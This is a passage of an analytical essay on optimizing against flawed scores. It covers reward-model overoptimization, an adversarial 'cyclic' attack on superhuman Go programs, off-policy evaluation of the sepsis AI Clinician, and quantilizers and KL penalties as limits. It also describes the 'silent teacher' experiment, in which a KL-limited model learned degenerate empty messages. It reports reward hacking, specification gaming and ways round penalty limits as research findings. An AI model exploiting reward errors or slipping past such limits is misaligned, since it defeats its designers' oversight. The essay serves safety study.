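*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which also gives the correction formula above, shows that the true value can fall as the score rises. If noise were the only problem, a higher score would still mean a better action on average, though the improvement would be smaller than the score suggested.

They studied reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy while tracking the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the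 one with the highest proxy score.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score leveled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b. Since d is a square root, all the benefit is gone at four times the divergence that gave the best result. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Ten nats is about as far as move 37 was from human play.

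Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and optimization will then produce answers far too long to be useful. Larger proxies and more training data made the fall smaller. In their tests, a penalty on KL divergence did no better than stopping optimization early.

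Later work found similar curves in other settings, with some exceptions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four patterns: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

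The original experiment had a weakness because it used a model in place of the truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used problems with known answers instead. On school mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest reward score reached 79.3% accuracy at best, but only 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Ignoring the reward score and picking the most typical of the 512 answers, a simple form of pessimism, reached 22.1% on those tasks. For that reward model and those tasks, an unusual answer with a high score was much less likely to be correct than a typical one.

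Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can justify departing from the starting policy. In a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the data, σ the spread in true quality among answers, and p the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further away can't raise this ceiling. If pM is 1,000, that happens at about 7.6 nats, and if it is a million, at about 14.5. Going twice as far therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much data in this case. Their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and again had a large model play the human, fit the predicted dependence on data well.

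### Strong on average, beatable in places

Even a very good evaluator can be badly wrong. Go programs are about as good as evaluators get, and KataGo, the program that later reviewed moves 37 and 78, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The opponent's best strategy involves a "cyclic" group, stones that form a closed loop. KataGo badly misjudges how safe such a group is, and loses it. The strategy worked even when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, so more search was not enough to correct the error. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the strategy without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

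KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from the attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the cyclic attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 program. The developer added positions from that attack to the training data, but another version won 56% of its games against the May 2024 program running at 65,536 simulations per move. Training on attacks seems to have made new ones harder to find, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program. But the training didn't remove the weakness, even though the researchers say humans can easily handle these positions.

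This is only a small reason to doubt KataGo's evaluation of move 37, because nobody constructed that position to make it fail. An evaluator's average strength is good evidence of its accuracy on positions that come up in ordinary play, but much weaker evidence of its accuracy on positions someone found by searching for its errors.

A system that optimizes a score does something close to that search, even if nobody intends it to. In the opening example, the check passed 5% of bad proposals, but that rate came from proposals that had not been selected for passing it. If the system has tried thousands of variations and kept those that do well on this check, the bad ones might pass half the time. A proposal that passes would then have a 3.5% chance of being good, instead of 27%.

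### What expert records can't show

One could look up how an action worked when experts took it instead of relying on a score. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would do from records of another. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain the usual method, importance sampling, and why it fails for unusual actions.

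Suppose the records cover N patients. Let Rₙ be the outcome for patient n, β(a|s) the probability that doctors give treatment a to a patient in state s, and π(a|s) the probability under the new policy. The estimated value of the new policy is

V = (1/N) · Σ wₙRₙ, with wₙ = Π π(a|s) / β(a|s),

where the product runs over all the treatment decisions for that patient. The weight wₙ is large if the patient's treatment was common under the new policy but rare among doctors, so the few such patients stand in for the many who would get that treatment under the new policy.

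Suppose a new policy makes a single decision and always gives treatment B, which in fact saves 80% of patients. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and there are records of 10,000 patients.

| How often doctors gave B | Patients who got B | Weight of each | Typical error in the estimated survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 percentage points |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 percentage points |
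| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 89 percentage points |
| Never | 0 | undefined | no estimate possible |

The patient numbers are averages. In the third row, the estimated survival rate is 0% about 45% of the time, 100% about 36% of the time, and an impossible 200% or more the rest of the time. In the last row, the formula divides by zero. The records contain nothing about B, so no other formula can help without extra assumptions.

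The evidence is much weaker when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. Gottesman and colleagues used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Treatment lasted 13 four-hour steps on average. If doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the new policy's treatment at each step, only about two of those patients would have received every treatment the policy would choose. In their tests, the simplest estimates of a policy's value varied by many orders of magnitude more than the whole range of possible values.

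The alternative is to build a model of how patients respond and simulate the new policy in it. The resulting estimates vary less, but they can be consistently wrong. On the researchers' scale, the doctors' actual treatment was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. The model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

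### The AI Clinician

Three of Gottesman's coauthors also worked on the best-known attempt to learn better sepsis treatment from patient records. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree a lot about how much of each to give.

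The system used 48 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort patients into 750 states. Every four hours, it could choose among 25 dose combinations. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital, with a reward of +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died. For safety, the designers left out any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the data. They built 500 versions, chose the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound, and tested it on records of about 79,000 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

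The AI's policy there had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

Testing on data from new hospitals and using a lower bound both protect somewhat against the optimizer's curse. The mortality finding is less convincing than it sounds, because sicker patients tend to get more aggressive treatment and are also more likely to die. Patients who received unusual doses may have died more often because they were harder to treat. The designers adjusted for this by sorting patients into states based on 48 measurements, but a doctor at the bedside can notice things those measurements don't include.

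The value estimate has a related problem, because it depends mostly on the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's recommendations. The designers used a version of importance sampling that divides by the total weight, which keeps the estimates within a sensible range but adds some bias. They also assumed that the AI would follow its own recommendation only 99% of the time, so that no patient's weight would be zero. If the other 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other options, a treatment step that differs from the recommendation still counts about 2,400 times less than one that matches, other things being equal.

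In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues pointed out that, in most of their own runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the no-drug policy scores well because the method evaluates it only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI's policy could not have benefited in the same way, because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They also noted that the critics had used a different model and far fewer patients.

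The reply shows that the AI wasn't simply recommending neglect. But it also concedes that the method can give a dangerous policy a high value because of which patients remain in the calculation, and some other imbalance could inflate the value of a policy that recommends more drugs. The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, at most 5% had, so even a system that its designers had deliberately kept close to precedent often relied on little evidence.

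Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Later work mostly studied how people might use it safely. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed it against four defined clinical hazards. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to examine how the system's advice affects what doctors prescribe.

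Another study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put doctors in a simulated ward and gave them some deliberately unsafe recommendations. "Unsafe" meant that most clinicians would consider the recommendation inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists confirmed the choices. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the right treatment for certain and that some unusual doses might be better for particular patients. Doctors would have to distinguish those doses from harmful ones, possibly without any explanation from the system. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still describes most of the evidence on AI-guided treatment as retrospective. Eight years after the original claim, it seems nobody knows whether the AI Clinician's policy would save lives.

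### Why has nobody done it?

Even when we can't estimate an action's value from the records, we may learn something from the fact that experts never took it. How much we learn depends on why they never took it, and that reason affects what share of proposals we should assume are good before running any check. The shares below are invented, and the checks are from the opening example.

| Share of proposals that are good | After one pass | After two independent passes | After two passes with correlation 0.28 |
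|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 85% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 52% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% | 10% |

Experts may have left an action untried because none of them thought of it. In that case they never judged it, so its absence from their demonstrations is little evidence against it. This is more plausible when there are a huge number of options, as with computer programs or molecules, than when doctors have been choosing among a few doses for decades.

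An action may be untried because no human could perform it. No nurse could adjust a drip every ten seconds all night, so the absence of that treatment from hospital records isn't evidence that it would fail. But it does mean that nobody has had a chance to notice the treatment's side effects.

Perhaps people tried the action and gave up. That would be much stronger evidence against the proposal, and it would justify something like the bottom row of the table. Such failures can be hard to discover because people tend to keep poor records of what didn't work. A system that learns only from current practice couldn't distinguish an abandoned idea from one nobody ever had. An old failure doesn't always rule the action out, though, because the original obstacle may have disappeared.

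Experts may also have ruled out an action without trying it because they had good reason to expect harm. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to sepsis, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. There were no records of very sick patients going untreated, because doctors knew how dangerous that would be. The algorithm therefore rated an option with no known outcomes above options with bad ones.

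Experts' reasons can also be wrong, or apply to fewer cases than they realize. For instance, the Go textbooks' objection to the early 3-3 invasion applied to the usual follow-up but not to AlphaGo's shorter one. Anyone who knows the reason for a rule can at least check whether it applies to the new proposal. The four explanations also overlap in practice, and finding out which one applies usually requires asking the experts.

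A serious objection to this suspicion is that experts share teachers, textbooks and habits, so they may all overlook the same good options. Kohli's formula for judges gives a rough idea of how much this matters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. If the same were true of experts choosing actions, the formula implies that a thousand experts all avoiding an action would still be evidence against it, but only about as strong as three to ten experts avoiding it independently.

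The reply is strongest where trying something different is risky for the individual. A doctor who follows standard practice and loses a patient is easier to defend than one who experimented, so a good option could go untried for a long time even if many doctors suspected it was good. The reply is weaker for sepsis doses, where practice varies so much that the records cover many alternatives. It also applies to the AI models that might do the checking. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, so replacing a panel of experts with a panel of models could easily enlarge the shared blind spots.

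Shared habits are a good reason to test more unexplored options, but they don't show which of those options are good. Even if they raise the share of good proposals from 2% to 10%, a third of the proposals that pass a single check will still be bad.

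## Limiting how far a system may move from expert behavior

A designer who can't fully trust a high score can still use it if something limits how much the score can change the system's behavior. The usual approach is to start from a base policy and limit how much more often the system may take any action than the base policy does.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit, the "quantilizer", while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer ranks a base policy's actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*).

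The designer first needs a base policy β, such as a model of how often people take each action. The system ranks the actions by score, keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q, and discards the rest. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. The table shows the result for a made-up example with five actions.

| Action | Proxy score | Base policy | q = 1/10 | q = 1/100 | q = 1/10,000 |
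|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 9% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 0.99% | 9.9% | 99% | 0 |
| E | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

Action E might be a brilliant idea, or its high score might be an error. A system that maximizes its score chooses E every time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 1/10 chooses it once in 1,000 times and usually chooses C.

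Every action that survives the cut becomes 1/q times likelier than under the base policy, and every other action becomes impossible. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets only the leftover probability, so it gains less.) If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then Q(a) is never more than β(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm from the action that the score leaves out, with c(a) at least zero. Then

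Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (β(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ β(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the last sum is the base policy's. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 therefore has at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm, and one with q = 1/100 has at most 100 times. The proof assumes nothing about the harm except that it is never negative, so it covers harms the designers never thought of.

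No other method can get a higher expected score with the same guarantee. If a policy were more than 1/q times as likely as experts to take some action, a harm that came only from that action would break the guarantee. Protection against every possible harm therefore requires the cap on each action. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

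Suppose action E causes 1,000 units of harm and the others cause none. The expected harm is 0.1 under the base policy and 1, 10 and 1,000 under the three quantilizers. Each quantilizer's figure is the maximum its guarantee allows. This worst case occurs when the highest-scoring actions are the harmful ones, as in reward hacking.

### What move 37 would require

To play move 37 every time, a quantilizer must raise the move's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1. This requires q to be at most 1/10,000, which makes the guarantee 10,000 times weaker. With q = 1/100, the quantilizer would play the move at most 1% of the time, however high its score.

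A guarantee that weak is useful only if the experts are very safe. If they cause a particular disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 100 decisions. If they cause it once in 1,000 decisions, the formula gives a limit of ten disasters per decision, which rules nothing out.

It would also take a lot of computing to run. The simplest way to build something like a quantilizer is to draw many outputs from a model that imitates people and keep the best, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes. Drawing n outputs makes each output at most n times as likely to be chosen, so the same guarantee holds with n in place of 1/q. But 10,000 draws from a human-like policy would include move 37 only about 63% of the time. The post argues that this is a lot of computing for a small gain, because the pressure toward high scores grows only with the logarithm of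 the number of draws.

It also argues that a quantilizer gets more dangerous as it gets more powerful, because a stronger one relies on rarer outputs. For example, a model of human text asked to write as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist might, in a rare sample, write as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than score-maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from, and that the bigger worry is a base policy that is already unsafe. That seems right, and it makes the choice of base policy at least as important as the choice of q.

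*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the same worry about the base policy. It compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. But somebody has to supply a heap with few rotten apples and choose q. Lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk rises, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

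A quantilizer might also build an unrestricted maximizer to do its work, since that could earn a high score. MIRI argues that it will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base policy. That probably holds for a quantilizer modeled on doctors, but the argument is less convincing for one modeled on programmers, who routinely write software that maximizes things.

### When quantilizing helps

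Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. He splits an action's true value into the proxy score, U, and a hidden part, I, which covers whatever the designers left out of the score. He assumes that I averages at least −k over the experts' actions. This means the designers can leave something out of the score as long as the experts mostly get it right when they demonstrate the task.

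If the hidden part can never be positive, an action may be worse than its score suggests but never better. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is its average score, and no other method can guarantee more. Suppose k is 0.1, the experts score 5 on average, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 scores 8, and one with q = 1/100 scores 9. The guaranteed values are 4.9, 7 and −1. Some selection helps here, but the last extra point of score costs far more in possible hidden harm than it is worth.

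If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee instead comes from either maximizing the score outright or simply imitating experts, depending on the numbers. Go is close to this case, since a bad move can lose at most one game.

If both hidden harms and hidden benefits can be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Suppose surgeons sometimes take a shortcut that kills a patient, and about equally often make an extra check that saves one. The deaths and the saved lives roughly cancel in the surgeons' record. If the score measures only the length of the operation, a quantilizer that favors short operations would keep the shortcuts and drop the checks. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions are usually either very good or very bad. Much of medicine and business is probably like this, so the guarantee covers fewer tasks than one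 might expect from its short proof.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In Mountain Car, a car must climb out of a valley to a finish line, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Video Pinball used the game's own score, and Carey counted it as cheating to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring recordings of humans doing the tasks, from sets of 901, 3,835 and 380.

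Quantilizers achieved better true results than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the flaw in all three tasks. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 also did much better than plain imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Pinball, the only one for which the theory offered a guarantee. One likely reason for this mismatch with the theory is that a network trained on a few recordings only approximates a true quantilizer. The results support quantilizing as protection against a badly flawed score, but they don't show that it reliably improves on copying people.

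### Many small choices

The guarantee covers a single choice, but most systems make many. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 1/2 manages a company's payments, picking each one from the better-scoring half of what a clerk might do. No single payment is more than twice as likely as it would be with the clerk in charge. But a particular sequence of 20 payments can be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely.

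If each payment does separate harm, the total expected harm is still at most twice the clerk's, because the harms add up. But harm can also depend on the combination of payments, as when 20 ordinary-looking transfers together empty an account. The limit for that kind of harm is a million times the clerk's rate. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games among the known problems with quantilizers.

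A designer could instead quantilize whole plans, ranking sequences of 20 payments and picking from the better half. The factor of two then applies to the entire plan, including the payments' combined effects. But this leaves the system very little room to improve on the clerk. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base policy is ln(1/q) when no action straddles the cutoff, so q = 1/2 allows about 0.7 nats for all 20 payments together. Similarly, quantilizing whole games of Go with q = 1/10,000 would leave room for one move 37 and almost nothing else unusual.

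### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a word limit?

A more basic objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer limited to strategies with short descriptions. Suppose the base policy writes strategies as random bits, so each 13-bit strategy has a probability of 1 in 2^13, or 1 in 8,192. A quantilizer with q = 1/8,192 must then choose the best 13-bit strategy or one that scores at least as well.

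The argument also works in the other direction. The first several thousand entries of a fixed, computer-generated list of random strategies will usually include one that ranks in the top 1/8,192. An optimizer can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about 13 bits plus the instructions for generating the list. The two kinds of system therefore perform about equally well, apart from a constant number of extra bits. A limit on length isn't much protection, because a very short program can do a great deal of damage.

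The objection is strong if the base policy assigns high probability to short strategies, and much weaker if the base policy matches what experts do. "Delete all the backups" is a short instruction, but a competent administrator almost never does it, so its probability under the experts' policy is far lower than its length would suggest. Designers seldom have the experts' actual policy, though. They have a program that predicts it, and a good predictor may reasonably rate simple behavior as plausible even if no expert has ever shown it.

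### Penalizing distance

Developers of language models usually limit distance with a penalty on KL divergence instead of a quantilizer. The system learns to maximize

E[r] − λ · D(π‖β),

where r is the reward, β is the base policy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard reason for this: a system that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. In practice, the reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to each token, in proportion to ln π − ln β for that token.

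The ideal solution has a simple form, which *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives as

π(a) = β(a) · e^(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The system multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows with the reward. If β(a) is zero, the result is zero for any finite reward, so the penalty completely forbids whatever the base policy makes impossible. For everything else it only sets a price.

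Suppose move 37 gets a reward of 1 and every other move gets 0. With λ = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and the system plays the move about 3 times in 10,000. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and it plays the move 69% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it plays the move more than 99.99% of the time. If rewards stay between 0 and 1, this ideal solution makes no action more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was before, so the penalty works much like a quantilizer's cap.

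A fixed KL budget gives weaker protection than a quantilizer because it limits the average increase in log-probability, not how much more likely each action can become. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 causes it at most 1% of the time. A policy with a KL budget of 9.2 nats, the divergence of that quantilizer, could cause it about 71% of the time.

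*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with automatic answer-checkers, argues that a KL penalty keeps reward hacking rare only if hacking is rare in the base policy and the allowed divergence is small.

How well a KL limit works also depends on how large the errors in the reward can get, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows. The paper compares light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with size, with heavy-tailed ones, for which huge errors are less rare. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t², purely because of errors. A new policy could get a reward of a million once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behave exactly like the base policy. Its average reward would rise by about 10, but its divergence from the base policy would be less than 0.0002 nats. The new policy would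 be no more useful than the base policy, and a KL limit would hardly restrict the change.

Their result is much more favorable for light-tailed errors that are unrelated to true quality, because loosening the penalty can then keep improving the true value. In the two open reward models they examined, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for extreme inputs and found none that would raise the average reward much with a small KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of answers would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. A bounded reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, also prevents this failure. But Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

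### The predictor is not the expert

All these limits measure distance from a base policy, which is usually a network's prediction of what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that a system can stay close to such a predictor and still behave very differently from the people being predicted.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two towns each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Suppose an expert never takes some action, but a predictor gives it a probability of 1% because the evidence doesn't rule it out. The expert's divergence from the predictor is only about 0.01 nats, so the predictor is excellent by the usual standard. A system that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the expert, because the system sometimes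 does what the expert never does. If the system took the action every time, its divergence from the predictor would still be only 4.6 nats.

Training a predictor on expert records reduces the expert's divergence from the predictor. Safety depends on the system's divergence from the expert, which can be large even when the expert's divergence from the predictor is small.

Cohen and colleagues then prove that the gap can be especially large in new situations. Their theorem concerns an idealized predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the expert behaves. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The predictor then reduces the weight of programs that fit the record badly.

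Let E be some event that has never happened, such as the calendar first showing the year 2040. Every hypothesis about the expert has a twin that behaves identically until E happens and from then on does whatever gets a near-maximal score. No amount of data gathered before E can favor one over the other. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Since this holds for every hypothesis, the twins together must have at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the predictor's total weight.

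Once E happens, a system can start maximizing its score and pay only for that small share. Its total divergence from the predictor, for the rest of its life, is at most

Δ · ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vβ) + d.

Here K means the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the scoring rule, E is the event, and vβ is the score the system aims for multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to everything so far, which the search for a good policy needs as an input. The constant d covers the code for the search itself. (The paper states a slightly looser bound, dividing by ln 2 instead of multiplying.)

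The bound doesn't depend on how well the experts behaved. It also doesn't grow with how long the system runs, because the switch to strange behavior is penalized only once. After the system has acted strangely for a while, the predictor assigns a high probability to more strange behavior.

If Δ were 800 bits, the length of a 100-byte program, the bound would be about 555 nats, far more than move 37 requires. But spread over a million tokens, that is less than 0.0006 nats per token, which someone monitoring the average could easily miss.

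More data helps with this problem, because the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complicated to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions even after enormous amounts of driving.

This brings back the objection about short descriptions. A predictor of this kind has to keep assigning some probability to simple behavior that isn't in its data, and an optimizer can exploit that.

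Replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance could make things worse. KL divergence is at least infinite when a system gives any probability to an action that was impossible under the base policy. Total variation distance measures only how much probability moves between actions, so moving 1% adds the same distance whether the new action was common or impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the score gain probability, even if the base policy copies the expert perfectly.

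### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral, an open model that had learned only to predict text. A separate copy of Mixtral played the student. Another program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

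The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty per token but couldn't find a weight that worked. Either the system found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the system never learned anything. They then built a network that can't exceed a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three systems with the larger budget and four with the smaller. They discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

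With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which the rating program scored at a neutral 0.5. That score is mediocre for a single reply, but a 256-token conversation has room for many empty replies, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't send empty messages reliably, but it used almost all of the 10 nats trying to, with moderate success.

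Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, as in the theorem. Once the conversation contained several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more, so staying silent added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in the shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

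Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily trained teacher won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The judge preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time. Yet 10 nats is a fairly strict limit. A policy that always did one particular thing could stay within it only if the base model did that thing at least once in about 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the system stayed within 10 nats of the base model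 while moving more than 10 nats away from the people whose writing the base model had learned from.

A system that always plays move 37 differs from expert behavior by 9.2 nats, so a limit high enough to allow this is about as high as the one that produced the silent teacher. A lower limit might have prevented the silence, but it would also have prevented a system from reliably playing move 37.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes another easy way around a penalty, in training that rewards a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. The penalty applies to each changed token, so the model incurs less of it by changing only the final answer than by changing a long chain of reasoning. This encourages the model to leave its reasoning mostly as it was and settle on one final answer, whether or not the reasoning supports it.

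Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could build the ideal predictor in their theorem, and that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment also didn't test the step of the argument that says behavior with a nearly maximal score tends to be simple, because silence is simple regardless of how well it scores. It used only one base model and one rather artificial reward. But it does show that training can use a small KL budget to produce a lasting change toward simple behavior that people rarely exhibit.

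They also admit that any limit strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior may hold back superhuman ability, and expect their remedy to allow only "decently-superhuman performance". The remedy replaces the predictor with a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### How developers use the penalty now

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used this kind of KL penalty. Since then, many published methods for training models to reason have weakened or removed it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard form of the dominant method includes the penalty, but that some researchers have argued since 2025 that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning and should be dropped. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) mainly studies training with the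 penalty's weight set to zero.

There is a reasonable case for removing the penalty when a program can check the final answer, because the reward then has fewer errors to exploit than a model of human preferences does, and it can't exceed 1. But a bounded reward can still be wrong, and without the penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the model from moving far from its base policy.

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the penalty helps. A model with 7 billion parameters first trained on mathematics problems without a penalty, until its accuracy on separate test problems peaked and was about to fall. Training then continued from that peak with penalties of different weights. Weights of 0.001 (the value used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1), 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving.

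The model in this experiment was learning habits that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. It wasn't exploiting a wrong score in the usual sense, because the reward was based only on whether the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages answers the base policy would seldom give, but hardly discourages the model from abandoning good answers the base policy would often give. The model can therefore settle on a few familiar shortcuts with little penalty. Their alternative adds a correct answer from the earlier model to each group of attempts, which keeps the older solutions in the training data. With this change, the model kept improving for longer.

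Huang and colleagues also measured distance from the model at its peak instead of the original base model, and their full method can move the reference point again during training. That makes sense for stability, but the penalty then no longer limits the total distance from human-like behavior. Suppose the original model takes an action once in 10,000 times, and each of four rounds of training makes the action ten times more likely. No round moves the model more than 2.3 nats from where the previous round ended, but after the fourth, the model takes the action every time and is 9.2 nats from where it started. Limiting the total would require always measuring from the original model, and when Huang and colleagues tried that, performance quickly got worse.

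## Planning for the worst case and deferring to a mentor

Designers can also change how a system judges its plans, instead of limiting how far its behavior may move. The system rates each plan by the worst result it can't rule out. When every plan looks bad, a mentor (a trusted person or policy) chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealized agent that works this way in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They prove that enough pessimism makes the agent very unlikely to cause an unprecedented event, even if nobody has told it which events are bad.

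### How the pessimistic agent chooses

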